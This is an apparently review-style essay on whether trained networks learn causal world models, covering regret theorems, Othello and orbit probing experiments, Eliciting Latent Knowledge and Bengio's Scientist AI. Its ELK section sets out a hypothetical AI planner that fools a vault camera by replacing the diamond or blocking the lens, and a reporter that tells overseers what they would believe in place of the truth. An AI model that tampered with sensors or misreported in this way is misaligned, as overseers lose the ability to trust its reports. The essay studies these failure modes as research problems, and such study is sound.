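- The shifts can change any variable, including hidden ones, by a rule that depends only on its own value. For example, someone could fix the variable at one value or swap its values. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these changes and with losing some of its inputs.
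- Someone tells the agent which shift has occurred.

If the agent has zero regret, measured here in expected utility, under all these shifts, its choices determine the complete causal model of everything that influences its utility, directly or indirectly. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of a second variable and the agent cares only about the second's average.

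The idea of the proof is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Consider again the person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. They should carry it if the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Now suppose we tell an agent with the same losses that someone will set the pressure to low with probability q, and will otherwise keep the day dry. If rain has probability r when someone sets the pressure to low, the overall chance of rain is qr. The best agent will switch to carrying the umbrella when

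q × r = 0.1.

If the agent switches at q = 0.125, we can infer that the chance of rain is r = 0.1/0.125 = 0.8. With the pressure set to high, it switches at q = 0.5, so r = 0.2. Pressure therefore affects rain. If someone turns the barometer's needle instead, the agent switches at q = 0.2 whichever way the needle points. The chance of rain is 0.5 in both cases, so the needle has no effect on it. Richens and Everitt apply this method to the variables that affect utility directly, then to the causes of those variables, and so on back through the whole network.

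This test would detect an agent that treated rain as the cause of pressure, even though the agent's forecasts of ordinary weather would be perfect. The agent would expect a 0.5 chance of rain after someone set the pressure to low, so it would switch at q = 0.2 instead of 0.125. Just below q = 0.2, it would still leave the umbrella at home. The real chance of rain there is 0.16, so its expected loss would be 0.06 higher than if it carried the umbrella. An agent whose regret always stays below 0.06 therefore can't be choosing this way.

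Real agents have some regret, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. For small regrets, the possible error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. For low pressure in the umbrella example, it works out like this:

| Largest regret | Where the agent may switch | Estimated chance of rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | q = 0.125 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | q = 0.124 to 0.126 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
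| 0.01 | q = 0.113 to 0.138 | 0.73 to 0.89 |

With a regret of 0.1, the agent could carry an umbrella every day, and its behavior would reveal nothing. Weak causes can also go undetected. If turning the needle raised the chance of rain from 0.50 to 0.51, an agent with a regret of 0.01 could ignore that effect.

Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can use it to find good decisions under all these shifts, for any utility that depends on the same variables.

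### How much the theorem proves

The premise is very demanding. An agent that responds well to every mixture of changes to every variable can already answer a vast number of causal questions, so it isn't very surprising that someone can extract a causal model from its answers. More surprisingly, even a single decision, such as whether to carry an umbrella, can reveal causal relations among variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still have to learn part of the model.

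*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* raises two further objections. The first is that a real agent has to discover a shift through its senses, while the agent in the theorem receives a description of it from outside the world. Richens and Everitt argue that a known shift is easier to cope with than an unknown one, so whatever knowledge an agent needs for known shifts it also needs for unknown ones. This is logically valid, but an agent with no information about the shift would have to make the same umbrella decision under every shift. It couldn't keep regret low that way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

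Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that get no such description and must work out which environment they are in from what has happened so far. Suppose a robot may be on a dry floor or an icy one that looks the same, and at a certain spot it must brake late on the first and early on the second. A robot that does well on both must have different memories when it reaches that spot. If a good robot always reaches it, and at the same step in both cases,

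difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2 × shortfall / (discount × cost of the wrong action),

where the difference is the total variation distance between the memories in the two environments, and the discount reflects how late the robot arrives. With a shortfall of 0.09 in total reward, a discount of 0.9 and a cost of 1, the distance is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. The result doesn't show that the robot knows anything about ice. It only has to remember enough to tell the two cases apart, for example that its wheels slipped earlier. To recover how each floor behaves, Yamin and colleagues need the additional assumption that the memory can predict the values of many one-step goals.

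The other objection is that the theorem describes the agent's behavior, not its internal workings. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not contain a separate component that stores or consults that model. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* compares this to inferring a utility function from someone's bets, which doesn't show that they calculate utilities. The reconstruction also uses the observer's own list of variables. This may not matter much to a user who wants reliable decisions, but it matters more to someone who hopes to learn what a network represents by examining its internals.

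The restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment is less serious. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory.

None of these theorems shows that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine whether pressure causes rain or the reverse, no learning method can reliably infer the direction from them. The theorem implies that, in that case, no method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks learn the structure behind orbits or board games.

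### Many goals in one environment

An agent that stays in one environment may still need a model of it if it has to pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that observes the full state of a finite environment. The environment's rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then picking up a cup, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

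From the agent's choices, an observer can then estimate the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a robot's grip holds with probability 0.8, and the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.06. With up to 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.006. If the robot achieves only 10% of the best possible rate, the error is still at most 0.06 when the goals have up to 901 sub-goals. Even a robot that often fails at long tasks therefore needs an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

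The proof again uses the point at which the robot's choice switches. The observer gives the robot a goal that it meets if it turns left and at most k of its next 100 grips then hold, or if it turns right and more than k hold. A good robot will turn right if k is well below 80 and left if k is well above 80. The value of k at which it switches is therefore close to 100p, where p is the probability that a grip holds. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, so the robot doesn't have to be good at everything.

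Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that care only about the next step don't need to know these transition probabilities. If one action works with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, the agent picks the first, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that one can derive no useful bound on any transition probability from the choices of an ideal short-sighted agent.

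The sequel requires less of the agent than the 2024 theorem and recovers less. To pursue goals in one environment, an agent needs to predict the next state after each action, but it doesn't need to know how the parts of that state affect one another. If pressure and rain always change together between one step and the next, the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

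Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that a similar result holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it, provided that its goals refer to the real states. The agent might then achieve a goal without knowing it, and someone else would have to judge whether it had succeeded. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result fails, and an ideal agent may know nothing about the underlying world. So an agent rewarded for what the rain gauge shows, in one unchanging place, need not distinguish a perfect gauge from one that misses a tenth of the rain.

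*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the results to agents that do well on average but not on every goal, and finds similar limits. Different hidden processes can look the same on all goals up to a given length. Even an agent that knows the effect of every action may not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose each of two routes is jammed on half of all days, and a driver takes one of them each day. Storms might always jam both routes together, or exactly one route might be jammed every day. The driver's trips would look the same in either case, so a driver stuck on one route couldn't tell from past trips whether the other would have been clear.

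### What stability adds to accuracy

Accuracy on one distribution can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same data, but stability under shift can if the shift changes something they disagree about. For example, the three combinations of weather and gauge in the earlier table all predict the same readings in ordinary use. If someone pours water over the gauge the way rain would fall on it, however, they predict that the gauge will show rain with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. A model that stays accurate both in ordinary weather and under this shift has to get the miss rate and the chance of rain right, even though it has only been scored on readings.

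However, the mistake can add little to the agent's loss. Suppose the umbrella carrier's losses depend on the gauge, and someone mixes days of poured water with days when the gauge stays dry. Believing that the gauge never misses would then add at most 0.01 to the loss in any mixture, so only an agent with a regret below that would have to learn the miss rate. The shift also has to resemble real rain. If the gauge misses only light drizzle, pouring a bucket over it will not reveal those misses.

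Stability across the places where a builder has data is much weaker than the stability in the 2024 theorem. For example, a barometer's needle predicts rain equally well in every city where air pressure moves it. A model that treats the needle as a cause of rain could be accurate, calibrated and stable in all those cities, and its forecasts would be wrong only when someone turned the needle by hand.

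## Tests of whether a model has found the structure behind its data

To find out whether a trained network represents the underlying state, researchers test it in small worlds whose rules they know. They try to read the state from the network's internal activations, check its outputs against the rules, or teach it something new from a few examples and see how it generalizes. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

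### Reading the state from inside

Many of these experiments use Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps, so a disc can change color many times. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules.

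A probe is a simple model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, can predict the state of the board with over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onward. The probe classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move.

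A probe's high score can mislead if a simpler method would score almost as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a baseline for Othello that uses who placed each disc but doesn't compute the flips. Its accuracy was 0.80. A linear probe that sorted squares into black, white and empty got only 0.74, so that score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the baseline got 0.81 and the probe 0.99, which is good evidence that it does. Garg also examined probes that read the locations of places in New York City from the language model Llama-2. Their R² was between 0.22 and 0.36, but a baseline given only fragments of the place names got 0.33.

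A probe can also learn the task by itself. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin of MIT checked for this in a language model trained on programs that steer a simulated robot. Jin changed the meanings of the instructions to see whether the probe would adapt. It didn't, which suggests that the information about the robot's position and direction came from the language model.

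Even then, the network may not use the information. There is evidence that Othello-GPT does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers changed the network's activations to match a board with a disc flipped, and it then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

### Checking the outputs

The simplest check on a network's outputs is whether its most likely next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) shows that a network can pass this check without having learned the structure behind its data. Its networks learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them as allowing different ones. A map reconstructed from one network's routes contained streets that don't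 exist.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, blame the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can look up any earlier turn whenever it needs it, so nothing forces it to keep a compact summary of where the taxi is. They added a latent loss, so that the network also learned to predict its own next internal state. For comparison, they also trained a network to predict several turns ahead:

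| Training | Legal next turns | Valid new routes | Same continuation from the same place | Valid routes with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn only | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several turns ahead | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next turn and next internal state | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

In the detour test, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one 75% of the time. All three networks look perfect on the first measure, but none scores close to 1, the score a true map would get, in the fourth column. Predicting several turns ahead didn't help there, although *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it helped on a version of the data with only shortest routes.

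Output tests like these examine a trained network on the task it was trained for, so they don't show whether it could use what it has learned for anything else.

### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests a network's inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern it tends to infer from limited data. If a network has learned that the world consists of certain states, it should generalize from a few new examples as if those states mattered.

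One of their test worlds, the lattice, is a row of five positions. A marker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test then works like this:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 sequences and label each according to its final state.
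3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples.
4. Record the labels that it predicts for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
6. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

There may be no right answer for a state that was missing from the examples, so the test measures consistency instead of accuracy:

- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
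- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A network that always predicts 1 scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. Even an ideal network would score only 0.5 on the second, because random labels for two states match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
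| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks pretrained to predict the next move ranked a legal move first at least 99% of the time in both worlds. On the lattice, the transformer did worse than the LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry a running summary from step to step. That fits Teoh and colleagues' explanation. In Othello, pretraining did not improve the transformer's ability to treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

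### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also explains much else. The best-known result comes from Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the 20 billion tokens. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had predicted that the planet would not move.

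For the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were simple functions of these. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for very different states, and they also often gave similar states different predictions.

The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

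F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted forces. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, they gave a very simple predictor the true states, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

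Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no simple law. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are erratic, it will return a different one for each sample. Either way, the transformer had not learned to use Newton's law.

### As much of the board as legal moves require

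In Othello, the networks seemed to have learned which moves were legal rather than the full state of the board. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the real board.

They then split the second measure by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling different boards apart was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when the legal moves were the same. All five types of network scored higher when the legal moves differed, in Othello and on the lattice.

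The training objective explains why. The games consist of random legal moves, so if a board allows eight moves, the best forecast gives each a probability of 1/8 and has an expected log loss of ln 8. Another board with the same eight legal moves has the same best forecast, so telling the two boards apart doesn't improve the next prediction. The difference may matter several moves later, but a transformer can then compute what it needs from the full list of moves.

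Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, measured this effect during training. They split the training signal for representing a square into the part that came from predicting the next move and the part that came from elsewhere. The first part was clearly positive for squares that affect which moves are legal next, and indistinguishable from zero for other squares. Those other squares still got some training signal, because later positions in the sequence use information from earlier ones and because the network uses the same weights at every position. The network therefore also learns squares that it doesn't immediately need, but less reliably.

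### From a poor map to ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit experiment failed for reasons that are easy to fix. The first is that Vafa and colleagues' transformer starts with an unrelated random vector for each of its 7,000 coordinate bins, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the released network, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without the planet's exact position, the network can't compute its distance from the sun or the force on it.

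More bins make this worse. In a simpler one-dimensional world, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it didn't have to learn a map. This made long forecasts unstable, because small errors compounded until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to errors in its inputs, and it then predicted better than the version with bins.

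The network still didn't find Newton's law. With a memory of 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse, which linear probes could read with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. When the researchers cut the memory to two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's law works. For a short time step Δt,

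next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration.

| Change | What kind of change it is | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers instead of bins | Data format, and squared error instead of log loss | The network no longer has to learn a map |
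| Noise in past positions | Training data | Long forecasts become stable, and the network fits ellipses |
| Memory of 2 positions instead of 100 | Architecture | The network represents forces |

The loss changed only when the data format changed, and the step from ellipses to forces needed no new loss. Teoh and colleagues' results on taxi routes show that adding a loss can also help, but a builder who considered only the loss would have missed the change that mattered most here.

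Liu and colleagues' experiment was also easier than Vafa and colleagues'. Every star in it has the same mass, so the current position alone determines the acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses range from half to five times the sun's, so a network would also have to infer the mass, which takes at least three positions. Liu and colleagues also used linear probes instead of the inductive bias probe. Their network contains the force in a readable form, but they did not test whether it would use the force when learning a new task.

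### What a failed test means

One objection to the inductive bias probe is that it tests fine-tuning, not the network as it was before. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives evidence that the two can differ. Park trained a network on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. Park never gave it the cities' coordinates, but its activations formed a recognizable world map. Park then fine-tuned the network on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic.

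After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the network could use the new cities in all seven tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. Probes trained on the other cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning mixed distances with another task as when it mixed two tasks that didn't include distances. The network already had a good map when it failed to add the new cities, so a poor result after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the map was missing.

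Vafa and colleagues can reply that people use pretrained networks by adapting them to new tasks, so knowledge that doesn't survive adaptation is of little use. That is a fair defense, but their own results complicate it. When they fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which color had more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The pretrained transformer had evidently learned a lot about the board from pretraining, even though it scored no better on the probe.

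They also report that networks with better probe scores did better on this task and two similar ones, but they give the correlations without signs. Their tables imply that the correlations are negative. Across all ten networks, pretrained and not, accuracy correlates with their combined probe score at −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. The probe may still show what a network has failed to learn, but these results don't support using it to predict which network will adapt best.

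A network may also not need the true law. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network with the long memory predicted orbits better than the one that represented Newtonian forces, because fitting an ellipse to many points evens out the noise. A builder who chose between them by accuracy would have rejected the force-based network. The ellipse is correct for a single planet, but the force law is useful when the ellipse no longer applies, such as when a spacecraft fires its engine. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this.

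The evidence on larger models is thin. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they probably failed to identify it as the relevant law. Much stronger models have appeared since, but apparently nobody has published a full version of the test on them. The full test requires fine-tuning many copies of a model, which is expensive and often impossible for outsiders if the model is proprietary.

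All these tests require someone to know the answer, which is their most serious limitation. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher must propose a set of states before testing for it. Proposing one is easy for Othello, but not for a network trained on cells or proteins, where the goal is to find a structure nobody knows yet. Researchers can compare several guesses, as Vafa and colleagues did with boards and legal moves, but the right one may not be among them.

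Asking a model to write down its law avoids part of this problem, because people can then test that law with new experiments without knowing the true law. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model studied an invented two-dimensional world and wrote a program in which objects attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. It missed a second force that pushes everything steadily north. Anyone could expose that mistake by releasing one object far from the others. The model's law predicts that the object will stay almost still, but it would accelerate north.

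## Training for truth when the data are readings and claims

Most of what a model can learn about the world comes from instrument readings and things people have written. Either source can be wrong in ways that a prediction loss doesn't penalize. A model trained on readings from a faulty rain gauge learns to predict those readings rather than the actual rainfall, and a language model similarly learns to predict mistakes that many people share.

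Suppose 60% of the online posts that name a capital for Australia name Sydney, and 40% correctly name Canberra. Under log loss, the best forecast of the next such post gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, for an expected loss of 0.67. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 2.77, so training moves it away from the right answer. More posts of the same kind would only make the estimate of 60% more precise.

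Context somewhat helps a text predictor give true answers. If people on a geography forum nearly always name Canberra as Australia's capital, a good predictor will do the same after a prompt that resembles the forum. But it is still predicting what those people would write, so it will be wrong when they are wrong.

Some early language models told users that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, even when the prompt described an educated speaker. It is less clear how much current models repeat common errors. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that if the internet filled up with the sentence "the Earth is flat", models trained on it would claim the same unless later training corrected them. Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor, made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject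 conspiracy theories, Bengio agreed, except when a model is playing the role of a believer, but said that language models clearly reproduce biases that most people share.

That difference makes sense for a text predictor, because many people write that the flat-Earth theory is wrong, but few write against an error that almost everyone makes. Such errors are also the hardest to test for, because the people who write the tests probably make them too.

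### A camera that thieves can fool

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a similar problem with instruments, using an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond. The system's planner searches for actions that a world model predicts will make the camera show videos people like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens. The video would look perfect, and the model would have predicted it correctly.

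To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the model probably has to represent the picture in front of the lens somewhere in its internal state. To extract that information, the builders add a second output, called the reporter, which reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" But they can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

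At least two very different reporters would do well in that training:

- The direct translator finds what the model's internal state represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

When people judge the training cases correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for people to detect, which is when the builders most need the truth. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator, the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 training cases, training penalizes the direct translator for 100 correct answers and the human simulator for none.

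More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might fool every camera, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own AI.

### Two fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other looks for a plausible situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter.

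One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer, and training will penalize it.

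The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter fits every label because the operator also has only human knowledge, but it fails when the planner exploits a physical effect that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training an assistant that can explain everything the world model has learned might take far more computing power than training the world model itself.

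Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. This favors the direct translator if its dictionary between the model's concepts and human ones is simpler than the model of human reasoning that the human simulator needs. But the dictionary may grow with the world model, while the human simulator stays the same size. Suppose the human simulator takes a million numbers to specify. The penalty favors the direct translator if the dictionary takes 100,000, but it favors the human simulator if the world model represents the room atom by atom and the dictionary takes two million.

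The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes and gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. One prizewinner imagined a robber who raises a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer changes suddenly at that point, although the world has hardly changed, so the prizewinner proposed penalizing sudden changes. The counterexample is a world model that stores its information as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

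These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they worry that methods that work on today's models will stop working on much more capable ones. Better labels and simpler reporters might be enough for an ordinary security camera, but nobody can confirm this in the cases that people can't judge.

### Marking claims apart from facts

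Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to change the data and the training objective so that a model learns to estimate what is true instead of what people would say. They call the system Scientist AI. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, the nonprofit that is developing it. The method works like this:

1. Rewrite ordinary text as a record of who claimed what, and when. "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true, even though the claim inside it is false. Plain factual wording is only for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements.
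2. For each record that someone claimed X, add "X is true" as a hidden variable, meaning one whose value isn't in the data. A network called the explainer proposes other hidden statements that might account for the claim, such as the speaker's motives.
3. Train a network called the predictor to estimate the probability of each statement, given all the data.
4. To learn about X, ask the predictor about X in factual wording, not about what someone would write.

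The target in step 3 is the Bayesian posterior,

P(statement | context, data),

which comes from starting with a prior over possible causal models of the world and giving more weight to those that explain the data well. The prior favors models with short descriptions, as Solomonoff's does. The training loss must be zero if the predictor matches the posterior exactly and positive otherwise.

An example shows how this differs from predicting text. Ten websites report that it rained in a village last night. The prior chance of rain was 50%. There is a 50% chance that the sites report independently, each with an 80% chance of being right, and a 50% chance that nine of them copy the first, which is also 80% likely to be right. The village's rain gauge shows no rain. It misses 10% of rainy days and never shows rain on dry ones.

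| Explanation | Prior × probability of the data | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, sites copied | 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.275 |
| Rain, sites independent | 0.25 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.1 = 0.0027 | 0.037 |
| Dry, sites copied | 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.688 |
| Dry, sites independent | 0.25 × 0.2¹⁰ × 1 = 0.00000003 | almost 0 |

The probability of rain is 0.31, but the probability that an eleventh site will report rain is 0.99 if it behaves like the others. A perfect text predictor would give only the second number, while a predictor trained on marked claims could give either, depending on the question.

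### What the proposal assumes

The argument that the predictor will be accurate depends on several assumptions:

- At least one correct causal model of the world is among those the prior considers.
- As the data grow, they reveal more about how the world works, and nobody has selected them to mislead.
- The best explanations of what people say usually involve facts about the world, not just other things people say.
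- The hidden statements keep the ordinary meaning of their words.
- With enough computing power, the predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions that users ask.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the predictor will rarely make a confident prediction that the posterior doesn't support, such as giving a probability above 0.975 when the posterior is below 0.95. The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, because such a prediction is off by more than 0.025 and they have already assumed that errors of that size become rare. The proof shows what successful training would achieve, but not that training will succeed.

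Bengio and colleagues also specify what the software that marks claims must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm. They define honesty as closeness to the posterior, which can be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Fornasiere and colleagues add that their system would average over two theories that fit the data equally well rather than try to run an experiment to decide between them. So even a perfectly trained model would summarize the evidence fairly but might still be wrong.

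The paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of larger systems built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

### Truth, or what people would accept

The most serious objection is that the hidden variable "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would accept X", which is the human simulator problem again. Both meanings help explain why people write X, and the second is arguably the more direct cause, since people write what they believe. The verified facts in the data may not distinguish the two meanings, because anyone who checks a proof or runs a program will accept the result. A user could then ask a factual question and get a prediction of what well-informed people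 would accept.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable with a different meaning would have to fit paraphrases and translations of the statement, claims that contradict it, and related measurements, as well as the few verified facts. Explanations based on facts also tend to be shorter. If a chemical is poisonous, that one fact explains what toxicologists write, what laboratory instruments show and why workers fall ill. An explanation based on opinion would have to account for the instruments and the illnesses separately.

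This reply is convincing where there are plenty of readings, because a rain gauge responds to rain, not to people's beliefs about it. It is weaker for history, politics and people's motives, where nearly all the data are claims. A long-dead minister had actual intentions, but a variable for the historians' consensus about them might fit the surviving records as well as a variable for the intentions themselves.

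Bengio (2025) acknowledged the problem in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. When asked which part of the program might prove hardest, he said that the variables' meaning might drift and that he could not completely rule this out. The 2026 paper suggests testing whether the predictor treats factual questions differently from questions about claims, and whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. A predictor that consistently tracked informed opinion might pass most of these tests. A harder test would use a case where measurements later showed that the experts were wrong. The builders could train the predictor on the experts' claims and the raw measurements, leave out everything written after the correction, and see whether it disagrees with the experts.

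Wiblin raised a related worry, that a model might learn factual wording from mathematics and computer code but fail to apply it to psychology or geopolitics. Bengio answered that step 2 makes the model assign a probability to the fact behind every claim, in every field. If the evidence is weak, the probability should stay well away from 0 and 1. That would be a fairly safe way to fail, but only if the variable for each claim still represents the fact. If it represented opinion instead, the model would give confident answers wherever opinion was unanimous.

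The predictor's network might also contain information that it can't express in words, so it might sometimes give an uncertain answer to a question that its internal state could settle. Bengio therefore claims only that users could trust the predictor's confident answers, given enough data and computing power, and not that he has solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of an earlier version of the plan, argues that a system can't learn what causes what without making causal assumptions or taking actions. The earlier example of pressure and rain supports this, since two opposite causal models fitted the same records. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects. Bengio adds that the system can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next.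 Such records help unless something hidden influenced both the action and the result.

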